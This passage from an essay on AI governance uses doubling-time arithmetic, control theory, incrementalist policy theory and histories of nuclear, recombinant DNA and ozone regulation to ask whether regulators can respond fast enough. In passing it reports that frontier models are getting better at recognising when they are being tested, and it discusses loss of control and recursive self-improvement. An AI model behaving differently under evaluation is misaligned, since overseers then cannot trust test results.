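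### How much warning an alarm gives

Suppose that a capability doubles every *T* months and becomes dangerous at some level. People raise the alarm when it has reached 1/*m* of that level. The number *m* is then the warning margin. The capability still has to double log₂(*m*) times, so

warning = *T* × log₂(*m*)

If the response time is *R*, governance is in time only if

*T* × log₂(*m*) ≥ *R*

If an alarm goes off at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. That gives 12 months of warning at the recent doubling time of about four months, or 21 months at the older one of seven. A process that takes 24 months would be too slow in either case, because it needs a doubling time of at least eight months. California's 12 months from bill to first duties would be just enough at the faster rate if someone introduced the bill on the day of the alarm.

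The formula can be rearranged to give the latest point at which people can raise the alarm. The table does this for response times of three months (the US executive order of 2023), 12 months (California's law), 24 months and 51 months (the EU's duties for general-purpose models).

| Response time | Latest alarm if *T* is 4 months | Latest alarm if *T* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the dangerous level | 74% |
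| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |
| 51 months | 0.015% | 0.6% |

Doubling the response time squares the margin that an alarm needs, so slow processes soon require impossible foresight. If the dangerous level were a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, a 51-month process at the faster rate would have had to start when models had a horizon of about a minute and a half, and nobody would have believed the alarm then.

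All this assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up its own development, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last. Three doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.8 months instead of 12. The difference is small at first but grows with each doubling. To get 24 months of warning, people would have to raise the alarm at about one four-hundredth of the dangerous level instead of one sixty-fourth. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, all the remaining doublings together can never take more than 40 months. Under that assumption, a 51-month process that began today would finish too late, whatever the warning margin.

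### Correcting a moving target

The formula covers a single measure that must arrive before a single threshold. But in incremental governance, officials keep watching and correcting. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping unstable systems steady, offers a second test for that case.

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), a lecture to control engineers, uses the example of balancing a stick upright. A long stick is easy to balance, but shorter sticks fall faster, and a person's eyes, brain and arm are too slow to balance a very short one. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, had 27 people balance simulated sticks on a computer screen and added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick they could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as theory predicts, so doubling the total delay meant they needed a stick four times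 as long.

A simpler equation gives a general limit. Let *y* be how far something has strayed from where it should be. It grows at rate *a*, and the controller pushes back with strength *k* in proportion to what it saw a delay *R* ago:

d*y*/d*t* = *a* *y*(*t*) − *k* *y*(*t* − *R*)

Without a delay, any *k* greater than *a* stabilizes the system. But Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no value of *k* works once the delay *R* reaches 1/*a*. A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows at a rate of *a* = ln 2/*T*, so the delay must be less than about 1.44 *T*. That is 5.8 months if the doubling time is four months and 10.1 months if it is seven.

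Stronger measures do not make up for a delay that is too long. Suppose the amount by which the risk from AI exceeds the safeguards doubles every four months, and officials act on what they saw a year ago. The excess is now eight times what they saw, so a measure that matched the old problem is much too weak. If they make the measure far stronger, they will still be applying it at full force long after the problem has gone, then neglecting the problem long after it has returned, and the swings will get larger each time. A stronger correction also lowers the limit on delay, which falls from 1.44 doubling times to about 0.87 at twice the minimum strength.

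More elaborate controllers can tolerate longer delays, but the gain is limited. For a system with one unstable tendency of this kind, *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) reports an upper limit of 2/*a*, twice the limit for simple proportional correction. It applies to a fixed linear controller that must cope with every delay from zero up to the limit. The limit is 11.5 months for a four-month doubling time and about 20 months for a seven-month one, so a 24-month process is still too slow in both cases.

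Officials could instead act on forecasts. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that a controller escapes the limit if it predicts what the state will be when its correction takes effect and corrects for that. But any error in the estimate of the present state grows during the delay just as the problem does, by a factor of 2^(*R*/*T*). If *T* is four months and *R* is 24 months, an error grows 64-fold. The same factor appeared earlier as the margin an alarm needs, because both are the growth that occurs before anyone's action has an effect.

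The forecaster must also keep updating. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that a plan calculated once at the start can fail, however good it is, because a tiny initial error keeps growing and the plan doesn't respond to it. Their method also assumes that the controller knows how the system grows. If officials expect doublings every four months and the true figure is three months, their two-year forecast will be too low by a factor of four.

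Even a controller that acts promptly needs enough force. Stein explains that when control has a maximum strength, it can keep an unstable system stable only near its balance point, and beyond some distance it cannot bring the system back. A prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989. According to press reports Stein cites, its computer was commanding movements faster than the control surfaces could make. Similarly, a regulator whose largest fine is small compared with a company's revenue might be able to correct minor lapses but not major ones.

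The application to AI is only an illustration, because nobody has an equation for the risk from AI like the one for a falling stick. Regulators also do not respond in proportion to a deviation, and they can take steps that no simple controller can, such as banning a product or making a company liable before anything has gone wrong. But the equation does make precise the idea that frequent small corrections may make things worse if a problem doubles more than once while the authorities respond, even when each correction was reasonable on the evidence available.

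### How well the premises hold up

The greatest weakness in the arithmetic is the "dangerous level". Researchers can plot benchmark scores, but benchmarks do not measure harm. Releasing a pathogen takes materials, laboratory skill and a motive as well as a capable model, so a model might pass the supposed threshold without causing any disaster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that even demanding tests present neat, self-contained tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research. People who regard AI as a normal technology add that most harm depends on adoption, which grows more slowly than capability.

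These points suggest that there may be more time than the formula gives, but there could also be less. If the true danger point is half as high as people thought, they lose one doubling, which in the example cuts the warning from 12 months to eight. A user might also do harm with a model whose score seemed safe by combining it with other tools.

Measurement error can be larger than the warning margin. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the bottom. An official who had promised to act at one eighth of the dangerous level could not have told from that result whether the model was near the alarm level or already past the dangerous one. Noticing a change also takes time. The speed-up at Anthropic took about 13 months to become public, longer than the warning period in the example.

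Growth may stall, which could make the warning far longer than the formula gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the returns to training larger models may be diminishing, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration in AI software at roughly even. They expect limits on electricity and other inputs to stop the growth of training runs after roughly another 10,000-fold increase. At the recent rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years, too long for this limit to be much help to an institution that needs two. Growth might stall sooner for some other reason, but people would probably recognise this only after several disappointing models. Until then, they would have to either prepare for a danger that might never arrive or risk being unprepared for it.

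The premise about a minimum response time is the easiest to overstate. The FDA's 15 days come from a rule that people could change, and they account for only part of the month between the vaccine results and the meeting. Institutions can also do much of the work before an alarm, by drafting powers, hiring testers and agreeing on what evidence would count. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend several such steps, including starting work on institutional design earlier and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI.

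But it is unwise to cut short the hearing of objections when the decision cannot be undone. Robert Kennedy's remark supports both sides, because his brother's government needed more than a day to find the less dangerous course but found it in less than two weeks.

The argument is therefore strong against a process that starts only after the alarm and takes two years or more, when the harm is irreversible and depends mainly on model capability. It is weaker when harm builds up through adoption, and it gives no reason to think that every institution must take two years to respond.

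### What can change

In the worked example, a 24-month process had 12 months of warning. Changing any one of the formula's three quantities could close the gap. Companies or governments could lengthen *T* from four months to eight by slowing development. Testers could raise the alarm earlier, at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth. Or institutions could shorten *R* to 12 months.

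Some small changes help more than others. With three doublings left, each month added to the doubling time gives three more months of warning. Halving the alarm level gives one more doubling, or four months, but it causes more false alarms and relies on readings that officials can trust less. Cutting a month from the response time saves only that month, though it may be the change that a single institution can make alone. The changes can also be combined. If the doubling time were six months and the alarm came at one sixteenth of the dangerous level, the warning would be 24 months, and the process could stay as slow as it is.

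An earlier alarm does not raise the limit for repeated correction, because that limit depends only on the ratio of *R* to *T*. Officials who want to govern by watching and adjusting have to respond faster, slow what they are adjusting, or rely on forecasts.

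## The case for governing in small, correctable steps

The preference for small steps began as an argument that reformers know too little to predict how large changes will turn out. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He wanted reformers to pick an urgent evil, change one institution, such as unemployment insurance, and compare the result with what they had expected. A failed reform would then do limited damage, and people could correct it.

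Popper thought planners who change everything at once cannot learn from the results, because nobody can tell which change caused which result. Sweeping plans also hurt many people, and planners tend to silence the complaints that would show the plan is failing. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he added that the piecemeal reformer differs from the utopian less in the size of the reforms than in caution and readiness for surprises. By that reasoning, a large reform is acceptable if people can trace and reverse its effects, while a small irreversible one may not be.

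Lindblom's "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) describes how officials choose policies in practice. They compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one and come back to the problem later. Lindblom thought this was better than the textbook method of ranking values, working out the consequences of every option and picking the best, which nobody has the time or knowledge to do for a complex problem. People who could never agree on how to rank liberty against safety can often agree on a particular bill. Officials will overlook some consequences, but the groups that suffer from them will complain, and officials can take the complaints into account when they next revise the policy.

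Twenty years later, in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", Lindblom argued that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional big one. California's experience gives him some support, since the governor vetoed a demanding AI bill and signed a milder one a year later. But the method depends on people noticing harm while they can still correct it.

### When it pays to wait

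In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more before deciding has a value of its own. People lose this "option value" when they take an irreversible step, so anyone who ignores it will take such steps too readily.

Suppose a new AI product is as likely to be harmful as harmless. A rule would remove the danger, but complying with it would cost companies $60 million, which they could not recover if the rule turned out to be unnecessary. Without a rule, a harmful product would do $20 million of damage in its first year and $120 million afterwards. At the end of the first year, everyone learns whether the product is harmful.

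| Policy | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Never act | $140 million | 0 | $70 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $80 million | 0 | $40 million |

Waiting is better than either of the first two policies, because half the time the rule proves unnecessary. A government that considered only those two would act now.

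Now suppose the product is an AI model and its maker publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the end of the year, copies have spread so widely that no rule can prevent the remaining damage. Waiting then costs the full $140 million if the model is harmful, or $70 million on average, so acting now is the better choice.

Waiting can be the worse choice even when only part of the harm is permanent. If a share *q* of the later damage becomes unavoidable during the year, waiting costs 40 + 60*q* million dollars on average, so it is better than acting now only if *q* is below one third. The size of the harm also matters. If the permanent damage were $6 billion, any chance of harm above 1% would justify acting now.

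Arrow and Fisher were writing about wild land, which a developer can build on but nobody can restore, so they argued that the developer should wait. In AI policy, "waiting for evidence" usually means that the regulator waits while the developer carries on. If publishing a powerful model cannot be undone, option value is a reason to delay publication, which people who cite it only against regulation overlook. Rules can also become entrenched once companies and officials have organised their work around them, though a legislature can repeal a law.

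### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for governing AI gradually in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, not to suggest that its effects will be minor. Narayanan has since put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He therefore accepts that it may be transformative, but denies that the transformation will be sudden.

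Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Diffusion, the wider spread of their use, often has to wait for organisations, laws and habits to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. If so, the doubling time of capability is a poor guide to how long regulators have, and officials should watch adoption.

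They give several reasons to expect this to take decades. One is that people are slow to trust complex systems where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scoring, and found mostly decades-old statistical methods. One more complex tool, built by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to recognise cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

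Organisations also have to change before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around production lines. Some learning also has to happen in the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because companies couldn't safely let untested cars learn by crashing. Surveys that count AI users can overstate how much people use it. Some 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

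Much of this evidence is about older systems, and software firms have moved much faster than factories did. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code. Narayanan responds to this in a July keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He says writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and AI has not shortened the rest, such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. He also says the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence about why jobs change slowly, but it is less relevant to a danger that arises inside an AI company, where the users are also the builders.

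Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Governments would fund research on risks, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. They would counter phishing by improving email filters and training staff, since a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They would guard against biological weapons by controlling materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor regard most such measures as "no regret" policies, worth having whatever AI turns out to be.

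They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also leave society dependent on a few companies' models, where a single flaw or leak could affect everyone. They reject calculations like the $6 billion example, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to estimate the probability. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

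The objection to made-up probabilities is fair, but it doesn't settle what a government should do about harms it cannot undo. A government that allows an activity without estimating its risk is, in practice, acting as if the risk were small. *AI as Normal Technology* also makes a recommendation that conflicts with governing in small, correctable steps. It recommends that governments promote competition, including through open model releases, while improving their "readiness to change course" if AI develops differently than expected. The paper concedes that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but governments cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, rejects both the prediction of slow diffusion and the idea that governments can set "speculative"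 risks aside.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor defended resilience again in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks the risks justify restrictions on what companies can release. They argue that an intervention is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, the more it targets harms that are still unproven, burdens people who did not cause them or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of software for encryption, which later became the basis of online banking, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software.

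They also concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that freely available tools eventually strengthened defence because defenders know their own systems best. They admit that this transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

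Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, since open models soon match the best closed ones. This is a weaker argument for resilience than it appears. Protecting thousands of hospitals requires money from a legislature, coordination among agencies and work by each hospital. If dangerous capabilities become public within months, all of that has to happen within months too. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor describe US policymaking as sclerotic and the country's record on resilience as underwhelming. A delay of a few months might give a hospital enough time to repair its systems, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders some of that time.

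Narayanan has also been more explicit about when the framework would stop applying. In the July keynote he says it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, although he doubts that this would put everyone out of work. In September, commenting on Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, he warned against treating automated tasks as proof of faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify in advance, and he considers this bottleneck essential to human control. He thinks control could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, in which the process runs without people. He considers regulating it more important and more tractable than setting limits based on computing power.

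This moves him closer to his critics, because a rule against closing that loop would be precautionary. Such a rule would also be hard to time. In 2025 he and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. If they were right, there may never be an obvious point at which the loop closes, because each small transfer of work to AI will look much like the last.

### Anthropic tries transparency first

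Anthropic lobbied for the incremental approach and then declared it insufficient, which makes its policy a useful test. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have regulated the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. If a company has to follow a fixed list of requirements for future models, he says, it will probably spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

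Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws, supporting California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and a similar bill in Illinois early in 2026. Disclosure has option value because it costs little and produces evidence that legislators could later use to write better, more precise rules.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, wants the steps to be easier to correct. He praises Amodei's earlier call for narrow, evidence-based intervention, and complains that many state bills collect too little data to show whether they work and have no sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. One example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to make companies remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI companion. People might learn to ignore the reminders, so a sunset clause suits such a rule well. But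 Frazier also wants regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", and that standard fails when the proof would be an irreversible disaster.

By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He worried that the measures governments were starting to take were "at least a year out of step" with AI. At the recent rate, AI capability doubles three times in a year.

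He now wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that failed, but only on those grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

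Amodei runs a company that such rules would affect, and Frazier notes that this financial stake may influence his views. His defence of the earlier strategy is still reasonable. An FAA for AI would have had few reliable tests to apply in 2023, and a bad law might have discredited later laws. The strategy's weakness was that supporters of binding rules still had to begin the slow work of passing a law when the evidence arrived. Legislators could have set up an agency with limited powers alongside the disclosure rules and extended those powers as the tests improved.

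Amodei is still an incrementalist in one respect. He says the most powerful systems may soon need controls closer to those for nuclear materials, but he doesn't want governments to impose them yet. If his year-long lag is typical, governments could be late again.

### Dror's conditions and Etzioni's compromise

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror identified this weakness in "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?" (1964). He argued that small steps work only if current policy is broadly satisfactory and if both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Otherwise, officials will make small adjustments to a policy that no longer fits. He also feared that Lindblom's theory would give cautious administrators an excuse to avoid new ideas.

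Hospital software meets these conditions fairly well, because faulty diagnoses are an old problem and medical regulators know how to run trials and withdraw products. Frontier models meet them badly. By Amodei's account, their cyber capabilities changed the problem within months. The means of dealing with it are changing too, as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

An incrementalist can reply that rapid change makes grand plans even riskier, because they depend on forecasts that are likely to be wrong. This is a strong objection to a detailed code for machines that nobody has built, but a much weaker one to a simple power to stop a release, which does not require forecasting exactly what the next model will do.

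The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise in "Mixed-Scanning: A 'Third' Approach to Decision-Making" (1967). He imagined a weather satellite system with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other examining places where the first had spotted something. He argued that governments should likewise review their whole direction periodically and take a few fundamental decisions, then work out the details in small steps. He thought incrementalists overlooked how much those few decisions determine. For example, US defence spending roughly doubled as a share of the economy when the country entered the Korean War, and Congress made only modest changes to that level for years afterwards.

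Amodei's proposal fits this pattern. Creating an agency that can block a model is a fundamental decision, and the agency can then revise its tests with each model. The hard part is recognising a fundamental decision in time. Everyone could see that the United States had entered a war, but a company that hands over its research to AI one task at a time may never make a single decision that looks fundamental.

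### Which risks suit small steps

Small steps work best when people can see a harm, trace its cause and undo most of it. Biased hiring tools, faulty diagnostic programs and self-driving cars all fit this description. After a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually tell what went wrong, and officials can take the company off the road, as they did when they revoked the licence of the robotaxi firm Cruise. A legal scholar writes in a review on the website Jotwell that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against early laws on catastrophic risks does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Legislators can start with present harms now and correct their mistakes as they see the results.

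Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Harm from AI companions and persuasive chatbots could be just as hard to trace to its cause. Gradual rule-making can still work in such cases, but the first steps have to produce evidence, or regulators will be guessing each time they revise the rules. One such step would be to give independent researchers access to company data.

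Cyberattacks fall between correctable and irreversible harms. A hospital can restore its records and repair its software, which favours gradual improvement. But a sudden jump in attackers' abilities may overwhelm many hospitals at once. Small steps are adequate if defenders get access to a powerful model well before everyone else does.

Narayanan and Kapoor trust controls on materials and equipment to defend against biological weapons, while Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile whoever is right, and officials can improve it gradually. But nobody can learn by trial and error from an engineered pandemic, from publishing the weights of a model that makes such an attack much easier, or from letting AI research advance beyond human understanding. In these cases, governments need the power to intervene beforehand, though they can still adjust the tests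 and thresholds as they learn.

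## What the governance of earlier fast technologies shows

Governments have dealt before with technologies that could do irreversible harm and that spread faster than the law. Four cases have well-documented dates: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, ozone-depleting chemicals, and leaded petrol. In each, experts gave a clear warning early, but the first binding rule took from about one year to half a century to arrive.

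### Nuclear weapons

Physicists warned the US government about a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck argued that the United States could not keep the underlying science secret for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder. Diplomats began work quickly. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission, and in March a US committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a plan for international control.

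The plan did not rely on inspection alone, because a government could secretly use a civilian plant to make bomb material. It called for an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Nobody else would then have a legitimate reason to operate one, so finding a national plant would itself be a warning, well before that country had a weapon.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and at the end of the year it refused to endorse the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so better drafting probably would not have won him over.

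The UN continued its procedure anyway, and on 16 September 1949 the Security Council voted to forward the commission's papers to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb 18 days before the vote, and President Truman announced the test a week after it. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

By August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the US Congress had put nuclear materials under a civilian commission. The law was meant to protect the American monopoly and did not limit the number of weapons, but it shows how quickly a legislature could act when it had authority over everyone concerned. Nobody had that authority over countries, and the first binding international limit, apart from a 1959 treaty that kept nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, was the test ban of 1963. By then the US stockpile had grown from about ten bombs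 in 1946 to about 28,000, doubling roughly every year and a half.

In March 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public campaigns against testing followed. Formal talks on a ban opened in 1958 but stalled over verification. A country could detect explosions in the air from far away, but distinguishing a small underground test from an earthquake seemed to require inspectors on site. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments and Britain agreed in under two weeks to ban all tests except those underground. France and China refused to sign, and the other three kept testing underground and building weapons.

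The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the five that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 or more countries might have the bomb by the mid-1970s, but today nine have it. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American and Soviet pressure on allies and the difficulty of making bomb material, which takes large plants that are hard to hide.

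### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) recounts that Pollack feared the experiment might cause cancer in people. He and a colleague drafted a warning to two journals but never sent it. Berg agreed to postpone the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, reports that about eighty people at a school in Sicily stayed up until midnight that summer arguing about the hazards of genetic engineering.

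The public warning came three years later. By then, researchers had put an antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*, and the gene worked. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the field was small, the list of forbidden experiments was short, and the two men behind the first cloning experiment, Stanley Cohen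 and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the principle they adopted, that containment should match the estimated risk, and should be stricter at first and change as people learned more. Researchers would have to keep deferring a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. For much of the rest, they would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In one class, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside.

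The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes, but NIH paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold funding from anyone who disobeyed. Nobody had to pass a law or set up an enforcement agency. Private companies later complied voluntarily.

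Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by spring 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements. He issued the guidelines without waiting for an environmental impact statement, although he knew opponents might accuse NIH of breaking the law. The final statement took until October 1977.

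Within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. The revision went through a workshop, two rounds of hearings and a long review by government lawyers, while NIH defended two lawsuits and Congress considered a dozen bills, none of which became law. The new version took effect in January 1979, so correcting the rules took 30 months, longer than writing them. Because the original rules were too strict, the delay mainly slowed research, but it could have been dangerous if they had been too lax.

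### The dispute over Asilomar

In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the outcome of Asilomar a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops, but they also think the early fears were greatly overstated. That makes Asilomar weaker evidence for self-regulation than its reputation suggests, because rules against a small danger may not have prevented anything. The better defence of the pause is that nobody could have known this in 1974 and that pausing did little harm.

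Historians have objected more to what the organisers left out. The campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes Charles Weiner's judgement that the meeting excluded ethical questions and possible abuses, and dealt with "the means, not the ends". Susan Wright, who wrote a book on the politics of gene cloning, goes further in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She argues that the meeting existed to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. Both outlets campaign against what they see as lax control of biotechnology, and Wright's claim about motives is hard to prove.

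The historian Matthew Cobb explains in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that the participants at Asilomar did not discuss biological weapons because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were taking part in it. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb writes that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme.

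*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, finds that the press was already discussing genetic engineering widely in the early 1970s, so the organisers of Asilomar could not have thought that only specialists cared about the larger questions. Sixteen journalists and four lawyers attended, but the scientists made the decision. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalls in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that most participants were excited about doing the work, although the dangers were the reason for the meeting. According to Cobb, they accepted restrictions because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

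Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually makes the public distrust them. The National Library of Medicine instead credits the scientists' caution with calming public fears. Later events partly support Hurlbut, since towns from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to San Diego held their own hearings and opponents went to court. Fredrickson had tried to prevent such a reaction by holding a public hearing in February 1976, which many scientists resented. But the protests faded and Congress lost interest, so the distrust did not stop the research.

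A narrow agenda did have one advantage. Cobb points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve. The fiftieth anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, was broader. About 300 people from six continents attended, including social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities. They discussed biological weapons, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, public involvement, and the use of AI in biotechnology. Instead of reaching a single conclusion, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of those attending. Cobb reports no debate, even at this broader meeting, on altering human embryos or on gene drives, which can spread a modification through a wild population.

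Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until its harms become overwhelming. The patent shows why timing matters. But the history of the ozone layer counts against his second, stronger claim, because governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals even though a large and profitable industry already depended on them.

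### The ozone layer

In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they are stable and not very toxic. Molina and Rowland realised that the same stability would let CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Because CFCs last for decades in the air, the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

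The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning. Spray cans were easy to regulate because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. World CFC production fell, then rose again as other uses grew.

International agreement took longer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but did not commit to cutting CFC production. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, far more than anyone had predicted. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, fourteen and a half years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

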